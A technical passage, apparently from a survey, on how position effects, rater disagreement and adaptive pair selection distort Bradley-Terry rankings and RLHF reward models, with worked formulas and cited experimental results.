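This match cannot show that the corrected sensitivity is the true one. If the order is balanced and the quality gaps are small, the two estimates differ by a factor of $1-D^2$ however the position effect arises. Suppose a judge picks the first response without weighing the second in a fraction $D$ of comparisons and judges normally in the rest. Averaging then leaves $1-D$ of the judge's sensitivity, which is 20% instead of 36% at $D=0.8$. The estimate with the order term would also be too low, so the ratio of the two estimates would still be 0.36. The test does show that the approximation works for realistic quality gaps and new questions.

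The same uncertainty affects the Copilot Arena votes. If some users accept the first suggestion without considering the second, keeping only votes for the second suggestion gives correct score gaps. If all users consider both but favor the first by a constant amount, the same filter exaggerates small gaps by a factor of $1+D$, or about 1.7.

Adding the order term also improved predictions of held-out AI verdicts. Log loss, the average penalty for assigning a low probability to what happened, fell by 14% to 23% across the four datasets. Much of this gain probably comes from predicting the position effect itself, since knowing which response came first helps predict a biased judge's verdict regardless of content. Human votes are a better test of the scores. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat questions, the corrected scores lowered log loss for human votes by only about 1.5%, although the confidence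 interval excluded zero.

On MT-Bench, adding the order term also moved GPT-4 from second to first in the ranking from AI verdicts, ahead of claude-v1. The order of all six models then matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging, but the correction only swapped two neighbours on a short list.

Cai and colleagues tested the unbalanced case using verdicts from five order-sensitive judges, with 95% of comparisons in one order and 5% in the other. On all three benchmarks, a fit that ignored the order became much worse at predicting human votes, while fits with an order term remained stable.

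### What the records must contain

Estimating the order term requires recording, for every comparison, which item appeared first, who or what judged the comparison, and, for an AI judge, the prompt layout. The order is lost if the file stores only the preferred and the rejected response, or if the software relabels the winner as response A.

Each record should also identify the question, because judgments of the same question tend to share errors. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, confidence intervals computed as if these judgments were independent contained the true value only 83% to 84% of the time instead of 95%, even when the model included the position effect.

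If the order was recorded, the usual logistic regression only needs an intercept to account for it, because the signs in the regression already mark which item came first. Chi and colleagues recorded the position of every suggestion but fitted their ranking without an intercept. They randomised the order, which prevented the position effect from systematically favouring any one model. But if the 86% rate also holds for equally good suggestions, the gaps between similar models in their ranking are only about half their true size.

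The comparisons must also allow the fit to separate the order term from the scores. According to Cai and colleagues, they do so if and only if the comparison graph is connected and contains a loop with a nonzero order sum. Each step around the loop adds 1 to this sum if the item being left appeared first in that comparison, and subtracts 1 if it appeared second. One pair compared in both orders forms such a loop, with a sum of 2. The four-essay chain has no loop, so its results could equally come from a position effect or from real differences in quality.

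A loop of three pairs also meets the condition when each pair appears in only one order, but the estimate then relies on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. Suppose raters have no position effect and the better item always appears first. A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The fit attributes the inconsistency to order:

$$b=\ln 3+\ln 3-\ln 4=0.81.$$

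This implies a nonexistent 69% preference for the item shown first and cuts the estimated gap between A and B from 1.10 to 0.29.

Repeating some pairs in the opposite order avoids this confusion because only the items' positions change. For a given rater and layout, judging 200 pairs once in each order is enough to estimate the average lean on those pairs to within about ±0.1.

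## What happens when raters differ?

Raters differ in care, expertise and taste, and in how an option's position affects their choices. Most rankings and reward models pool all the judgments as if one person had made them. The damage depends on how the raters differ.

### Noise, shared bias and taste

Some raters are noisier than others. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a noisy rater as one who may answer at random part of the time or may have low sensitivity. Suppose half the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the other half toss coins. An item whose true score is 2 higher than its opponent's then wins 69% of the votes, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes estimates a gap of 0.80. A true gap of 4 is estimated as 1.05. The estimated scores are too close together, but their order is still right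 if every pair gets the same number of judgments from the same mix of raters.

A bias that all raters share is harder to notice. If everyone overrates long answers by 0.5, the longer of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. More votes do not remove this false gap. Because all the raters lean the same way, only outside evidence, such as questions with known answers, can reveal it.

Raters may also want different things. Suppose two equally large groups compare A with B. In one group A's score is 3 higher, and in the other it is 1 lower, so the average gap is 1. A wins 95.3% of the first group's votes and 26.9% of the second's. The pooled win rate is

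$$\tfrac12\,(0.953+0.269)=0.611,$$

which corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.611/0.389)=0.45$. Nobody holds that view, and it is less than half the average gap. The groups lie 2 above and 2 below the average, but the logistic curve flattens at the top. Relative to the 73% that a gap of 1 would produce, the enthusiasts add 22 percentage points and the others subtract 46.

The pooled fit can even reverse the order. If the second group makes up 70% of the raters, the average gap is still +0.2 in A's favour, but A wins only 47% of the votes.

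The average gap may not be the right target. A gap in log-odds measures how consistently people choose, so people who care just as much but read less carefully would have a smaller gap. Averaging the gaps of different groups assumes that gaps of the same size reflect equally strong preferences in each group.

### Pooling as a Borda count

When all pairs are sampled equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that pooling votes from different raters therefore gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks items by their win rate averaged over both raters and opponents. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for each item. A penalty on the squared scores does not change the order. If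 some pairs are sampled more often than others, the fit may not produce the Borda ranking.

An example from their proofs shows how far this can be from the highest average value. In the example, each rater always picks the item they value more.

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

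A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to either alternative. But B beats C 90% of the time, so B's average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A, and the pooled fit ranks B first. The fit depends on how many raters prefer an item, but not on how strongly they prefer it.

Pooling does recover the order of average values under a further condition. Each rater's departures from the average must be independent across items and have the same distribution for every item, and the differences between these departures must be spread around zero. Ordinary noise can satisfy this condition, but it fails when some people love an item and others dislike it, while everyone finds the other items in the list acceptable.

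No other way of processing the comparisons solves the problem in general. Suppose half the raters value B 3 points more than A, and the other half value it 1 point less. In a second case, the first half value B 1 point more and the other half value it 3 points less. If raters always choose what they value more, the votes split evenly in both cases, although the average favours B in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grant out, which benefits the majority a little but harms poorer students a lot.

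They also tested pooling on a real dataset that mixes two criteria. In half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred a harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The figure was 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both.

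Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number. The responses themselves explained 89% and 77% of the variation on the separate halves of the data but 53% on the combined data, so the method detected the conflict without data on which criterion applied. Ranking responses by the bottom of their range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13% in the better of two versions. Without this rule, the same version had a rate of 32%, worse than ordinary pooling, so the improvement came from the rule. The rule suits safety, but it would also penalise a harmless answer that divides opinion.

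### When different raters see different pairs

The examples so far assume that every pair gets the same mix of raters. If the mix varies, the fitted scores can reflect raters' tastes rather than quality. Suppose A is a short answer, B a long one and C in between. One group of raters scores them 1, −1 and 0, and an equally large group scores them −1, 1 and 0, so all three are equal on average. If both groups judge every pair, each item wins half its comparisons. But if the raters who like short answers compare A with C, and those who like long answers compare B with C, then A and B each beat C 73% of the time, and the fit places C a full point below both. If the groups swap pairs, C comes out on top. Because only two of the three pairs are compared, the fit again matches the data exactly, so checking it against the data wouldn't reveal the problem.

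Differences in sensitivity cause a similar error. If two pairs each have a true gap of 1, but experts with a sensitivity of 2 compare one pair and casual raters with a sensitivity of 0.5 compare the other, the gaps will look like 2 and 0.5.

Adaptive selection can make this worse. Suppose a platform's morning raters favour short answers by 1 and its evening raters favour long ones by 1. The two preferences cancel if pairing is random all day. But if pairing is adaptive, the morning's results put short answers at the top, so in the evening the software mostly pairs answers of similar length, and the evening raters rarely get to choose between a short answer and a long one. If raters make that choice 100 times in the morning and only 20 times in the evening, short answers win 65% of the comparisons and appear 0.64 better, or about 111 points on the chess scale.

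Sending close pairs to whichever rater is available adds to the risk, because a rater's taste, like a position effect, matters most when the comparison is close. If one rater is online more than the others, that rater's taste may determine the order of the top items.

No study cited here measures how large this effect is in practice. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated 1,000 texts and shifted the perceived scores of up to 200 of them by 200 points on a 1,000-point scale. Pairing texts with similar scores still gave a more accurate order than random pairing. But the shifts were the same in every comparison, so the simulation tested shared bias rather than the effect of different raters seeing different pairs.

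The safest protection is to choose the rater at random for each pair. If that is impractical, the software should at least record who judged each pair and give raters some pairs in common so that an analyst can compare the raters.

### Models that estimate the raters too

Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension of the Bradley-Terry model for crowdsourced judgments, gives each rater $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1. The probability that this rater prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

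$$\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i).$$

A rater with $\eta_k=1$ votes according to the common scores. At $\eta_k=0.5$, the rater is equally likely to choose either item whatever the scores are, so the rater's votes have no influence on the fitted scores. Below 0.5, each vote counts as evidence for the item the rater did not choose.

*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) reports that Crowd-BT cannot recognise biased raters and treats them as random ones. For example, someone who always picks the left item gets a reliability $\eta_k$ near 0.5. If the display order is random, a rater who judges on merit half the time and otherwise picks the left item looks to Crowd-BT exactly like one with $\eta_k=0.75$. Crowd-BT then gives all of this rater's votes less weight, although the items' positions would help to show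 which votes carry information.

Their own model, factorBT, uses that information. It replaces the reversed term with a reaction to irrelevant features:

$$g_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-g_k)\,\sigma(r_k\cdot x).$$

Here $g_k$ is the share of judgments that rater $k$ makes on merit, $x$ records features such as which item is on the left, and $r_k$ describes how the rater reacts to those features. If a rater who tends to pick the left-hand item votes for the right-hand one, that vote is then strong evidence of the chosen item's quality.

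Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on 13,856 judgments by 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read. They then added simulated workers who always chose the left passage, until there were as many simulated workers as real ones. Only factorBT's accuracy remained stable, and it was also the most accurate method before they added any simulated workers. In a comparison of search engines where half of the added workers favoured the left side and half favoured one engine, Crowd-BT looked steadier than factorBT, a result they say needs further study. FactorBT can only correct for features that someone has thought to record.

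Recent work on AI judges uses sensitivity instead of reliability. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, model judge $k$'s choice as

$$\sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)\big),\qquad \gamma_k>0,$$

and estimate the sensitivities $\gamma_k$ together with the scores. Doubling every score and halving every sensitivity changes nothing, so they fix the scale by making the logarithms of the sensitivities sum to zero. In their simulations, the pooled model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

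On real data, they took six weaker judges and two stronger ones and compared each method's ranking with a reference ranking. The rank correlation was 0.83 for pooling and 0.92 for the judge-aware model, but the reference was the judge-aware model's own ranking from the full data, which favours that model. On Chatbot Arena data, the correlation with a ranking from human votes, a fairer standard, was 0.970 for pooling and 0.996 for the judge-aware model. The judge-aware model also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.2 on each score.

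One number per judge cannot represent a difference in taste. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, therefore add a term for structured disagreement. Judge $k$'s score for item $i$ is

$$S_{ki}=\gamma_k\,\mu_i+U_k\cdot V_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the consensus score, $V_i$ describes the item on a few hidden dimensions such as polish or technical accuracy, and $U_k$ is the weight that the judge gives to each. They keep the disagreement separate from the consensus by requiring the weights to average zero across judges and the hidden dimensions to be uncorrelated with the consensus scores.

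In their example, a coding expert and two generalists compare answer A, which is terse but correct, with answer B, which is polished but contains a serious bug. The expert rates A 0.5 higher than B, and each generalist rates B 1.75 higher than A, so A wins 30.6% of the pooled votes. The new model's consensus also favours B. The model shows that one rater disagrees, but someone still has to decide that the expert is right.

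They also simulated nine judges, six reliable only on mathematics and three only on coding, and withheld the subject of each comparison from the models. The new model recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, the sensitivity model in 35 and pooling in none. The table gives results on four real datasets. The stress test adds one source that always favours certain models and contributes about as many votes as all the other judges combined. The stress test figures are rank correlations between each method's rankings before and after this source is added.

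| Dataset | Correct predictions: disagreement model | Sensitivity only | Pooled | Stress test: disagreement model | Sensitivity only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 58% | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 70% | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 61% | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Dataset of Xu and colleagues | 62% | 61% | 61% | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

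Modelling only judges' sensitivity hardly improves the predictions, because it changes how confident a judge is expected to be, not which item the judge is expected to prefer. Modelling disagreement helps on three datasets, but a large bloc of biased judges can still distort the ranking, as the low correlations show. Yu and colleagues also say severe coordinated bias can distort the consensus.

The theory behind the sensitivity model also assumes that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair and that judges err independently. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases and adaptive designs to future work. These models are therefore least reliable for data in which the choice of pairs is most likely to be related to which judge sees them.

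### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

All these models need data that identify who made each judgment. If the choices are anonymous, a 50–50 split could mean that every rater is undecided or that half always prefer A and half always prefer B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such data determine only the overall win rate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the raters, none of the large family of methods that minimise an average loss can reliably estimate how much the gap between two responses varies from person to person, even with unlimited data.

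Asking the same rater twice resolves part of this. Let $m$ be a rater's chance of choosing the first item minus their chance of choosing the second, and let $\tau$ be the variance of $m$ across raters. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{two raters disagree})-P(\text{one rater disagrees with themselves})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the example with gaps of +3 and −1, two randomly chosen raters disagree 47.5% of the time, but a rater asked twice gives different answers only 24.2% of the time. If everyone shared the pooled gap of 0.45, both figures would be 47.5%. The difference of 23 percentage points therefore comes entirely from lasting differences between people. The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's tastes. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes the estimate of $\tau$ too large, so the repeats should be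 spaced well apart.

A forced choice can also hide indifference. Researchers can measure how common indifference is by letting raters declare a tie or decline to answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that separating indifference, inconsistency and lasting disagreement requires both this option and repeated comparisons.

Recovering the hidden groups themselves is harder. In their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of rater types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes the argument for this richer feedback to Chidambaram and colleagues.

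Full rankings can reveal differences between populations of raters that the overall split on each pair hides. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. But nobody in the first population ranks B first, while a third of the raters in the second do. Full rankings reveal this because each one records several of one person's preferences together. Several comparisons linked to the same known rater would also distinguish the two populations.

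### Pooling, modelling groups and discarding raters

There is a good case for pooling when one system has to serve everyone. If pairs are assigned to raters at random, pooling gives each vote the same weight, doesn't require deciding which raters belong to which group, and uses all the data to estimate one set of scores. It also ignores how strongly raters feel, which can be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

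Separate group scores are worth estimating when the disagreement lasts and someone can act on it. A developer could offer different responses to different users, or correct for a rater pool that doesn't resemble the users. In the earlier example, a pool with 70% of its raters in the second group gives A 47% of the votes. If the users are evenly divided, weighting the two groups equally raises this to 61%. Separate scores are less precise, since a group with half of the comparisons has standard errors about 40% larger. The analyst also has to choose the weights, which is a value judgment about whose preferences count.

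Discarding raters who disagree with the majority is the riskiest option, because it makes the data look better even if the result is worse. If the developer in that example removed the 30% who strongly prefer A, A's share of the votes would drop from 47% to 27%. Disagreement between two randomly chosen raters would fall from 50% to 39%, which could look like an improvement in a quality report. Crowd-BT can go further than discarding, because it may give a consistent dissenter a reliability near zero and then count each of their votes in favour of the item they rejected.

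Filtering can also remove useful judges by mistake. Position effects can look like low sensitivity, and when Liu and colleagues corrected for them in *OSCAR*, the set of three judges who seemed least sensitive changed on three of four datasets. Bugakova and colleagues similarly object to discarding all of a biased worker's answers, because some people are biased only when tired or confused.

Before dropping a rater, an analyst should check whether the rater is careless or disagrees with the majority. Asking some questions twice helps, because a dissenter usually repeats their earlier answers while a careless rater contradicts them. A rater who always clicks on the left will also look consistent, unless the repeated question reverses the order of the options. The analyst can also use golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend golden questions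 that have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary ones. A dissenter should pass them, unless the "known" answers only reflect the majority's taste.

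## What do these distortions do to reward models?

An error in a ranking affects only the items that raters compared. A reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so an error learned from a few comparisons can spread to all responses with similar features. Training a language model against the reward model then makes those features more common.

Even a small error in a reward model can matter. Suppose responses vary independently in quality and length, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is quality plus 0.3 times length. The model ranks 91% of random pairs correctly by quality. But if the developer samples 64 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-64 selection), the chosen responses are on average about 0.67 standard deviations longer than usual, and the extra length doesn't improve their quality.

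Reinforcement learning exerts similar pressure, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise as the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A reward gap of $g$ therefore multiplies the odds of writing one response rather than the other by $e^{g/\beta}$.

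*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers raters whose state at the time of judging shifts a 50% preference to 53%. That shift corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.12, but with $\beta=0.1$ the gap multiplies the odds of the model writing the favoured response over the other by 3.3. A model that used to write the two responses equally often would then write the favoured one 77% of the time. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and real training usually stops short of the best solution.

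In the formula, multiplying all rewards by 1.5 has the same effect as cutting the penalty by a third. Scale inflation would therefore push a language model further from its starting point, even though it doesn't change the order of a ranking.

### Which distortions reach the reward model?

Researchers have followed some distortions into trained reward models. For others, the only evidence comes from ranking studies.

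| Distortion in the data | Expected effect on the reward model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairing stretches the scores | Reward gaps too large | Inferred from ranking studies |
| Some kinds of pair are rare | Low accuracy on those pairs | Training on different datasets |
| Near-duplicate responses | A different kind of response gets the highest reward | Training experiment |
| Order effect, with random order | Reward gaps too small | Inferred from training with random label errors |
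| Order effect, with newer responses always second | Features of newer responses gain or lose reward | Inferred from ranking studies |
| Bias shared by all raters | The favoured feature earns reward | Training experiments |
| Raters with different aims | A compromise between the aims | Training experiment |
| Different raters see different pairs | Rewards reflect who judged what | Inferred from calculations |

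*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives an example of a bias passing from a judge into a reward model. Its AI judge, Gemma, compared responses under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to these judgments still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The effect appeared in all three models in the study and extended to types of text left out of training. The researchers could see the unwanted weight because this reward model adds up weighted scores for named behaviours, whereas an ordinary neural reward model has no single weight to inspect. They could also fit a version that does not allow the unwanted weight.

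Such habits can also come from the responses in the dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork dataset, which developers had used to train all four reward models it studied. Some stylistic features appeared at different rates in chosen and rejected responses, so a reward model could use them as shortcuts. Raters may have liked these features, or stronger language models may have used them more often. If stronger models are the reason, choosing more varied pairs would help, but retraining the raters would not.

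Random labeling errors shrink the reward gaps between responses long before they much change the order of the responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs. The average reward gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong in a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were wrong in a model with 2 billion. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% wrong labels.

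This is what the arithmetic predicts. If a fraction $f$ of the labels is wrong, a true win rate $p$ becomes

$$p(1-f)+(1-p)f,$$

which moves towards one half but does not cross it while $f$ is below one half. An order effect in balanced data does the same, so it should also shrink the rewards without reversing them.

Errors do much more harm when they are concentrated in close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model's preference flipped on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the largest gaps. Order effects and differences in taste matter most in close pairs, which many adaptive rules select. But reversing every close pair, as Wu did, is harsher than a balanced order effect, which at worst makes their labels random.

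Wu also asked 50 people to choose between two responses and explain their choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time. This suggests that people hold many such preferences weakly. The swap happened after the choice, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of recorded labels are wrong.

Reward models can also have position biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) moved the correct answer among the four options of multiple-choice questions and found that all the reward models it tested were biased towards some positions, with deviations of 2% to 28%. These are positions within a text, so the result doesn't show that the order in which raters saw responses caused the bias.

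Some reward models compare two responses directly, much as an AI judge does. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), such a model initially favoured the second response. Its average preference moved close to 50% during reinforcement learning but kept fluctuating between batches until the researchers added a weighting that accounts for position. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes another approach, which rewards the judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders.

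The mixed helpfulness and harmlessness experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues is still the most direct evidence of how disagreement among raters affects reward models. None of the studies cited here changes which raters see which pairs and then trains a reward model on the resulting comparisons.

### Training on pairs from different sources

The comparison distribution matters for a reward model because fitting gives more weight to common pairs, as it does in a ranking, and because the model must later score responses unlike those it was trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same reward model, a linear function of a fixed language model's internal representation, on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested each version on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions and responses, with labels from a strong reward model.

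| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs can distinguish between reward functions that disagree about the test responses. For two candidate functions $f$ and $g$, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the reward gaps they give to a training pair. In its basic form, connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of $f$ and $g$, of

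$$\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\text{ over the training pairs}}{\text{variance of }f-g\text{ over the test responses}}.$$

If this quantity is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on almost every training pair and still score the test responses very differently. For a ranking in which each item has its own score, the quantity reduces to a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is.

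The two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity and low accuracy on general instructions. But HH-RLHF was slightly less accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the highest accuracy despite lower connectivity than SHP. The datasets also differ in topics and raters, whereas simulations by Pukdee and colleagues changed only the distribution of responses. In those simulations, low connectivity predicted low accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Extremely easy and extremely hard rejected responses both lowered accuracy.

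### The feedback loop in repeated training

A reward model trained once on the original language model's responses tends to become unreliable as the language model improves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the original responses mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model has learned little about the high end of the scale. Several developers have therefore repeated the whole process:

1. The current language model writes responses to a set of prompts.
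2. Raters compare pairs of these responses.
3. The developer retrains the reward model on the judgments.
4. The developer trains the language model against the new reward model, and the updated language model writes the next responses.

This is adaptive data collection even if the developer pairs responses at random, because earlier judgments shaped the model that writes them.

In the design that Wolf and colleagues study, each round adds new responses, and the same version of the language model writes both responses in a pair. Raters therefore never compare a response from the fourth round with one from the first. If each response had its own separate score, the comparison graph would be disconnected, and the data couldn't determine how scores in one round compare with scores in another. A reward model can connect the rounds only through features that their responses share. If every response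 in the latest round has a new habit, comparisons within that round can't show whether the habit is an improvement.

The loop can also make an early mistake harder to correct. Suppose the reward depends on length through an unknown weight, and the lengths of two responses differ by $d$. Comparing them gives $d^2p(1-p)$ of information about the weight. If the reward model overvalues length, training makes all responses long, and the differences within pairs may shrink. Halving $d$ cuts the information from a close pair to about a quarter. None of the experiments described here measures how much this slows correction in practice.

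Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of training. A language model with 410 million parameters wrote the responses, a reward model with 70 million parameters learned from 1,000 new comparisons per round, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters played the role of the human raters. After a single round, training the language model too hard against the small reward model drove the simulated rater's score below zero. After four rounds, that score stayed positive when each round restarted from the original language model, although a small gap remained between the learned reward and the simulated rater's. Most methods they tested improved little after the third round.

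Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. A fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the gain seems to come from having more data, and little from mixing old and new. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safest. When it continued from the previous version, it did not recover from damage in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

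These results are encouraging for errors caused by missing data, which new comparisons can correct. They don't address errors that raters make consistently. The simulated rater applied the same standard in every round, had no order effect and defined the true reward. If real raters overrate length, new comparisons will repeat the mistake.

Reweighting can make old comparisons more relevant. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the problem as a change in distribution, in which the reward model learns from one model's responses but scores another's. Its method retrains the reward model every few updates, giving more weight to responses that the current model is more likely to write than the original was. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot training. The method needs the probability that the original model gave to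 each response. Weights can't replace responses that the original model never wrote, just as they can't replace pairs that had no chance of selection.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the language model's current responses during training. On a task that required complying with some requests and refusing others, the language model improved faster this way than with a fixed reward model.

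Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the response's reward. The source of the pairs still matters. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a basic Mistral model learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own, but two models that already had instruction training did worse with the stronger model's pairs than with their own. A new model's own responses are therefore not always the best training data, but the developer still needs judgments of them to check the rewards.

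### Does active selection beat random pairing?

Human judgments are expensive, so many researchers have tried to choose the pairs that would teach a model the most. The results conflict, partly because the experiments differ in which responses are available and what they measure.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in repeated rounds of DPO. In each round, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt. The active rule picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow general instructions. The labels came from judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

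Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did prevent some failures. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it changed by +0.1 and −0.4 points. The random results varied by about 15 points between runs because only some runs collapsed. The differences were much smaller for stronger base models.

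In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found much larger benefits. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote responses. A reward model estimated each response's quality and how uncertain that estimate was, a selection rule picked two responses, and an AI judge scored them. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows gains over the untrained starting point on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and on four language-model benchmarks.

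| How the rule picks two responses | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Two that are probably among the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| One probably good and one probably bad | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

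Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs with large gaps improved both reward models and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs worked better than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 to match the original full dataset, a smaller reduction in data. The study treats differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for fine-tuned models as insignificant.

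Comparing two strong responses gave a worse reward model than random pairing. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that adaptive selection can damage a reward model's accuracy. Always comparing responses from the same two models gave an even worse one, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. In that dataset, the larger model's response automatically counts as preferred, so a reward model could fit the data by learning to recognise which model wrote a response.

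The success of large gaps may seem to contradict the rule that even matches are the most informative. That rule applies to the score gap between two particular items. A reward model has to learn how features affect the reward. As in the length example, a pair that differs by $d$ in one feature carries $d^2p(1-p)$ units of information about that feature's weight. If the weight is 1, so that the reward gap equals $d$, this gives:

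| Difference $d$ | Better response wins | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

The best pair is therefore one in which the better response wins about 92% of the time. Large gaps help in this simple case because they make the effect of the feature easier to see. A real reward model depends on many features, so it also needs variety. This may explain why random pairs remained competitive.

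Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, got good results with nearly the opposite approach. Their rule calculates a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap, then picks the pair with the largest value of

$$(\text{half-width of the interval})-|\text{estimated gap}|.$$

A positive value means the interval includes zero, so it is still unclear which response is better. The rule skips a pair with a wide interval if the winner is already clear.

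In theory, this can save many judgments. Suppose ten pairs each depend on a different feature, and nine have a reward gap of 1 while the tenth has a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule that only reduces uncertainty needs about $10/0.1^2=1{,}000$ judgments because it keeps testing all ten pairs. The new rule needs about $10+1/0.1^2=110$.

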